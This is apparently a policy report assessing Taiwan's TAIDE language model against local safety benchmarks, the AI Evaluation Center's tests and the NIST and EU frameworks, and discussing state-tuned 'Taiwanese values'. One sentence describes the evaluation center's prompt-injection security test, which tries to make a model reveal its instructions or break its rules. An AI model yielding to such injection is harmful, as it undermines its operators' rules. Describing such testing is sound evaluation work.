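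The thesis abstract reports no bias scores and names no models. The bibliography includes TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat and other Taiwanese models, but a citation doesn't show that Hsieh tested it. Tsai Tzong-han, who led the work on TAIDE's models, supervised the thesis, which the university approved in May 2024, a few weeks after TAIDE's first public release. He therefore knew of a local test for social bias well before the 2025 and 2026 versions came out.

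The *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* paper from MediaTek Research covers a wider range of local harms. Its benchmark has 400 prompts in six categories: scams, unlawful financial advice, medical misinformation, gender discrimination, hatred of social groups, and political manipulation. Half are harmful, and the other half look similar but are harmless. In one pair, the first prompt spreads a rumour that eating shrimp with lemon is poisonous, and the second debunks it. A filter that only looks for suspicious words would get one of them wrong.

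The benchmark tests whether a safety model can spot harmful prompts, not how a chatbot answers them. MediaTek's safety model, Breeze Guard, beat IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 by 0.17 overall on F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many harmful prompts a model catches with how often the prompts it flags are in fact harmful. On scams the lead was 0.66, so IBM's model scored at most 0.34. The test somewhat favored Breeze Guard, because MediaTek designed the benchmark and trained the model on the same six kinds of harm. But the gap on scams is so large that a company adding a foreign safety filter to TAIDE should test it on Taiwanese scams first.

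That headline comparison does not include TAIDE, and neither does the paper's survey of Taiwanese models. Even a good score would show only that TAIDE could recognise a harmful prompt, not that it would refuse one.

MediaTek's definitions are also useful because they show what it counts as harmful, so people can judge whether they agree. In the political category, dehumanising labels for either camp are harmful, including "Green Taliban" for the DPP's side and "Blue/White Pigs" for its opponents, while debate, satire and criticism of policy are allowed.

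### Should the state tune a model to national values?

Liu Ching-yi, vice chair of the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence, told Taiwan Panorama that sovereign AI (AI that a country controls itself) is "part of a struggle over democratic values". Lee Yuh-jye, quoted by Global Voices, made a more modest argument. He said Taiwan is too democratic to ban TikTok and could not ban the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot either, so it should at least give people a choice. Lee's argument is easier to defend because it holds even if many Taiwanese dislike some of TAIDE's answers.

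The objection is that a state-funded model with national values replaces one official perspective with another, and that Taiwanese people don't share a single perspective. Most don't identify as Chinese, according to polls mentioned by Radio Free Asia, but some do. Taiwan's parties disagree about relations with Beijing, and an Indigenous family and a government ministry may tell the island's history quite differently.

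Agreeing on what a chatbot should say is harder than the 2023 scandal made it look. KMT and DPP politicians were both alarmed by a chatbot that got the president, the anthem and National Day wrong, but they already agreed on the right answers. They would have more trouble agreeing on how a model should answer when asked whether people on the two sides of the strait belong to one nation.

A 2024 draft of Taiwan's AI Basic Act, quoted by the Control Yuan, partly reflected this variety. It called for the government to improve training data so that the results would preserve the nation's "diverse cultural values", and an explanatory note mentioned the rights of disadvantaged and ethnic groups. This is a better aim than teaching a model one set of Taiwanese values, though it is harder to turn into tuning examples.

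Supporters can reply that no model is neutral, so without TAIDE people would get the perspectives of American and Chinese companies. That is a good reason to build a Taiwanese model, but it doesn't settle which answers the model should give. Supporters can also rightly say that TAIDE is very different from a Chinese model under Chinese law, since Taiwanese users are free to ignore it, and that the comparison with Beijing's censorship is therefore unfair. But that freedom is less useful to pupils whose school has picked their chatbot.

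Another reply is that anyone can download TAIDE and change it. MODA told the Control Yuan that 22 of the 60 firms using its computing platform in 2024 had chosen TAIDE for further tuning. Open weights, the downloadable parameters, also let critics ask the model hundreds of political questions and publish the answers. But the weights don't show why the model gives those answers, and a firm that tunes it for customer service has little reason to re-examine how it handles politics.

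The project's list of sources shows that the model was trained on CNA and the legislative gazette. But the examples on "Taiwanese values" probably had a more direct effect on its political answers, and outsiders can't inspect those examples.

Competition from privately funded models may do more to prevent a single official view. *TAIONE foundation launches with NT$300 million to build Taiwan's open source AI* (Jing, 2026) reports that a new foundation plans to spend NT$300 million of private money over three years. *Wistron backs Taiwan open source AI model and boosts compute for startups* (Lee, 2026) reports that the electronics maker has also promised to support an open Traditional Chinese model. Private backers have their own politics and business interests, including in China, so their models will need the same scrutiny as TAIDE.

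TAIDE could best answer the objection by publishing its rules for political questions, with sample answers. The rules could require a straight answer about who is president and a fair account of the main positions on whether Taiwan should seek formal independence. KMT and DPP supporters could then check whether they recognised their own views in the samples. It would also help if the government explained what it means by "Taiwan values", since its AI Evaluation Center has a test indicator with that name.

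## How do TAIDE's aims compare with official tests and international frameworks?

In June 2023 the NSTC said that MODA would evaluate TAIDE. MODA set up the AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) that December, and by September 2026 it had compared 188 language models on how well they understand Taiwan. Models from American companies took the first three places. AIEC appears to have published no score for TAIDE.

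### Who tests and who certifies

TAIDE's developers attended AIEC's launch on 6 December 2023, along with Meta and Microsoft, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). One committee sets the center's policy and another reviews the technical side. The National Institute of Cyber Security (NICS) and the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a large government-backed laboratory, carry out the testing.

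According to *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026), an unofficial guide, a company seeking a certificate connects its model to the test system, practises on about 1,725 public questions, and then takes a formal test with confidential ones. ITRI runs the test, while NICS reviews the report and decides whether to issue the certificate. This fits the two-tier system that Audrey Tang, then digital minister, described to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in spring 2024 (MODA, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*).

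The separation stops a laboratory from certifying its own customers. It gives less protection when the customer is another part of the government, because MODA supervises NICS and ITRI depends heavily on public contracts. TAIDE at least belongs to a different ministry from MODA.

### Ten criteria, but tests for only five

AIEC's ten criteria are accuracy, fairness, safety, security, resilience, reliability, privacy, transparency, explainability and accountability. Tang said soon after the launch that AIEC tested a broader range of risks than its counterparts abroad. But MODA's draft testing guide, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引* (2024), defines all ten and gives language-model tests for only five: accuracy, reliability, security, privacy and fairness. Tang told the companies that software could check some criteria, while others needed experts or input from the public.

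The draft defines **accuracy** as how close an output comes to the true result, but its test checks whether the model uses Taiwanese vocabulary, not whether its answers are true. In Tang's example, a model translating "please give me some potato" should write *malingshu*, not *tudou*, which means potato on the mainland and often peanut in Taiwan. According to the 2026 guide, AIEC now also tests factual correctness and hallucination, partly with high-school exam questions.

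For **reliability**, the tester writes a short article around chosen terms and asks the model to pick out the keywords. The model also writes an article about a given word and then has to find that word in its own text. The tester also puts wrong or swapped characters into a sentence and checks whether the model's translation still recovers the intended word. These tests would not catch a summary that names the right things but misstates what happened to them, as TAIDE's sample summary about tax credits did.

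The **security** test uses prompt injection, in which the tester writes requests designed to override the model's instructions, trying to make it reveal them or break its rules. Of all the tests, this is the closest to a test of harmful requests, but it depends on the developer having set sensible rules.

To test **privacy**, the tester asks the model for identity-card, telephone and credit-card numbers and checks its replies for text in those formats. TAIDE might do well, since the team deleted phone numbers from its training text. The test would not catch the model naming someone from a court ruling, which is a more likely leak given TAIDE's sources.

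The **fairness** test changes one trait in a question and checks that the answer stays the same. The draft lists 16 traits, including nationality, religion, politics, pregnancy and disability. Unlike Hsieh's perplexity test, this one evaluates the text users would read. But the answer should sometimes change, for example when a pregnant woman asks about a medicine.

The draft has no separate test for harmless answers, one of TAIDE's main promises. It includes a safety criterion, but defines safety as preventing malfunctions that hurt people, property or the environment, and gives factories and roads as examples.

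A developer must also submit the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. AIEC's result therefore applies only to that configuration, and wouldn't cover a version of TAIDE that a bank had tuned on its own documents.

### What AIEC has said about TAIDE

Tang said that AIEC had begun a pilot evaluation of TAIDE and that people could already download the model from Hugging Face. Tang didn't give a score or name the version tested, but it was probably TAIDE-LX-7B or the Llama 3 preview, since the first public release came in mid-April 2024 and Tang left the ministry that May. The pilot was partly meant to improve AIEC's own testing, so a low score might have reflected problems with the test as much as problems with the model.

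Only the 2026 guide reports how TAIDE did. It reports that AIEC tested 42 models and that TAIDE beat Google's Gemma among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The guide dates the tests to 2024, which can't be right, because it ranks OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, first for reasoning among the large models. AIEC began this series of tests in March 2025, according to 三立新聞網's *鴻海研究院FoxBrain 台灣主權AI評測居全球第2* (2026). The comparison therefore probably took place between August 2025 and March 2026, when the editors last updated the guide.

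The guide doesn't give either model's score or specify which version of TAIDE was tested. If it was the August 2025 version, built on Gemma 3, the result could show what the Taiwanese training added. If it was an older version built on Llama, the difference could come from the base model. Either way, the result is weak evidence in TAIDE's favour.

Later reports name other Taiwanese models. mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* (2025) describes APMIC's model as one of the first Traditional Chinese models to pass AIEC's trustworthiness test, about 18 months after TAIDE's pilot. ACE-1 then ranked in the top five in the comparison AIEC published in May 2026, and first on "Taiwan values", according to Wang's *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*. In September, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led, and Taiwan's Yating came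 fourth, according to 吳's *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* (2026).

Companies publicise good results, so TAIDE's absence from these reports doesn't show that it did badly or even that AIEC tested it. But withholding a poor score is more reasonable for a private company than for a public project with "trustworthy" in its name.

### What the "Taiwan values" score measures

AIEC's comparison has three parts: Traditional Chinese, knowledge of Taiwanese society, and Taiwan values. *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果* (邱, 2026) reports that for the first two, MODA used Chinese and social studies questions from the past five years of the university entrance exam. These questions were written for students, so they weren't designed to favor a particular model. But the exam papers are public, so a model may have been trained on the questions and answers.

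The values part uses points on which Taiwanese society has reached some consensus, so officials don't have to decide what a model should say about independence, for example. But it also leaves out the questions where users most need to know a model's leanings.

The test may already be too easy for the best models. Foxconn's research institute announced in November 2026 that its FoxBrain v2.1 had come second overall, with 96.20% on Chinese, 91.37% on civic knowledge and 98.00% on Taiwan's core values. A score of 98% leaves almost no room to distinguish a very good model from a slightly better one. The institute cautioned that the scores reflect these questions and test conditions and do not show a model's ability in all language, reasoning or industrial work.

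Lin Yi-jing, the digital minister since 2025, said at the September announcement that a model usually has the viewpoint and ideology of the country that trained it. The results fit this claim poorly, since three American companies led the overall table, and the 2026 guide says that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had come first on Taiwan values in the earlier comparison. The guide also says that some Chinese models did reasonably well because they had learned from other models' answers, but it gives no evidence for this explanation.

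One explanation is that a large model has learned which answer a Taiwanese examiner expects. It might still use mainland assumptions when a user asks an open question without hinting where they live, as the Academia Sinica chatbot did with National Day. Taiwan may therefore still need its own model, but the high scores make it hard to argue that only a Taiwanese model can learn what most Taiwanese agree on.

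### What the international frameworks ask for

AIEC's criteria come mostly from abroad. Tang said they combine lists from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the EU, with some material from MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

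- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

AIEC's ten items are almost exactly NIST's list with the pairs split and accuracy in place of validity. Tang said that accuracy was the only one missing from NIST's list. NIST does discuss accuracy as part of validity, but it means closeness to the truth, which doesn't cover word choices such as which word a model uses for potato.

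The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It recommends that an organisation decide who is responsible for risks, work out how people will use the system, measure the risks in that setting, and act on the results. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, removing personal data may protect privacy but make a model less accurate, and the right balance depends on how the model is used.

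The EU's expert group on AI published seven requirements in 2019: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Human oversight and the effects on society have no direct counterpart among AIEC's ten. Accountability includes redress, a way for people harmed by a system to complain and have the harm put right.

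The expert group also treats consulting the people affected as part of fairness. TAIDE may have done more of this than its model card suggests. Tang told the companies that workshops in Taipei and Tainan in 2023 and an online discussion had produced "constitutional documents" for TAIDE's training. If so, members of the public had some say in the model's values. Tang didn't explain what the documents contained or how the engineers used them.

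ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from December 2023, applies to organisations. An auditor checks whether a company has a working system for managing AI risks, with measures such as assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that the company's models are good.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document them, give the businesses that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful models. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The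 European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

TAIDE compares fairly well on training content. Its model card names individual sources and often gives their dates, which is more than many commercial developers publish. Its negotiated licences also look like a serious copyright policy, though the web pages in RedPajama are an exception.

Much of the Act probably wouldn't apply to TAIDE even if someone offered it in Europe. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. TAIDE's team trained a model of the same size on another 43 billion, about 0.3% as many. European law would therefore leave most of the duties with Meta, which knows nothing about the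 "Taiwanese values" examples.

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025, which took effect in January 2026. Its seven principles are sustainability and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. They are close to the EU expert group's requirements. The Act mainly instructs the government and contains no fines for developers. It requires MODA to develop a system for classifying risks. According to the Control Yuan, a cabinet-level meeting had already asked MODA about such a system in September 2024. The NSTC, which funds TAIDE, is the central authority for the Act.

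### TAIDE against the ten criteria

The table below adds an eleventh row for local fit because that was the project's main aim. "None known" means that neither the project nor an outside tester appears to have published a result.

| Criterion | What TAIDE stated | What it did | What was publicly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct information about Taiwan | Added news, laws and reference works | Outside exams in 2024, with mixed results |
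| Fairness | Less "information bias" in answers about Taiwan | Added Taiwanese text | None known for stereotypes |
| Safety | Blocking of inappropriate responses | Filtered gambling and pornography from the text | None known |
| Security | Advice that users add their own precautions | Nothing described | None known |
| Resilience | No specific aim | Nothing described | None known |
| Reliability | A reliable base for companies and agencies | Ran "basic testing" on the Llama 3 version | Quality of office tasks, but not consistency |
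| Privacy | Users can keep files on their own computers | Deleted email addresses and phone numbers | None known |
| Transparency | A goal for future AI rules | Published the models and a list of sources | Outsiders can examine the models, but not the tuning examples |
| Explainability | No specific aim | Nothing described | None known |
| Accountability | Evaluation by MODA | Licensed much of the text; published a disclaimer | A pilot with no published score |
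| Local fit | Taiwanese language, culture and values | Continued pretraining and tuning | A small local-knowledge test in 2024; an unofficial report that TAIDE beat Gemma |

Most of the work in the third column took place before or during training. The frameworks put much more weight on what happens afterwards, such as who watches for failures, who can switch the system off, and where people can take complaints. MODA's draft guide does too, asking organisations to monitor AI systems after release, separate development from testing, protect whistleblowers and give people affected by a system a way to seek redress. TAIDE's documents describe a model and its data, and say little about this.

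TAIDE, by contrast, addressed local fit, which the international lists mostly leave out, and AIEC had to add its own tests for it. A model could satisfy NIST's characteristics while writing like someone from Shanghai, unless its users complained that this made it invalid for their purpose. The EU's diversity requirement concerns exclusion and discrimination, so it would cover a model that served Taiwanese users badly, but a model could meet it without having a national perspective.

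### How much can TAIDE leave to others?

TAIDE's makers can reply that these frameworks judge finished systems, whereas TAIDE is a base for others to build on. The draft guide partly supports this argument. Following the EU, it sorts systems into four risk levels by use. A chatbot is "limited risk", so its developer may decide whether to test it, but a system that grades students or screens job applicants is "high risk", and the guide recommends testing. The same copy of TAIDE could power both, and the NSTC can't supervise every use or handle complaints for a bank it has never dealt with.

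The government also assumes that others will do more of the adaptation and testing. MODA's *晶片驅動臺灣產業創新－AI產業應用與普及發展計畫* (2025) proposes adapting TAIDE, MediaTek's Breeze or foreign open models to particular industries, with separate test data for each industry. The plan aims to help 1,400 companies use the results.

But the same plan says that many small firms, traditional manufacturers and service companies lack data and experience in training models. These firms would struggle to discover that a model invents details or gives worse answers to some groups. NCHC's workshops are also open to beginners, and DIGITIMES's event page *從研發到產業* (2026) says that participants build applications with tools that require no programming. This is a good way to get more people using the model, but it weakens the reply, because users who know less about AI depend more on the tests that the model's developers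 ran.

TAIDE's team can't pass some duties to users, because only the team knows which answers it used to teach "Taiwanese values", what its filter removed and which problems it found before release. Under the draft guide, developers should inform downstream businesses about known limits, remaining risks and conditions for safe use, but TAIDE's disclaimer is too general to give them that information.

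Testing the base model once also takes less work than having every user repeat the tests. Each firm that tunes TAIDE would still have to test its own product, since tuning can change how a model behaves, but they could all start from the same published results on false statements, stereotypes and harmful requests. TAIDE's team is in the same position when it builds on Llama or Gemma, and the draft guide expects organisations that use someone else's model to check it for fairness, privacy and security problems.
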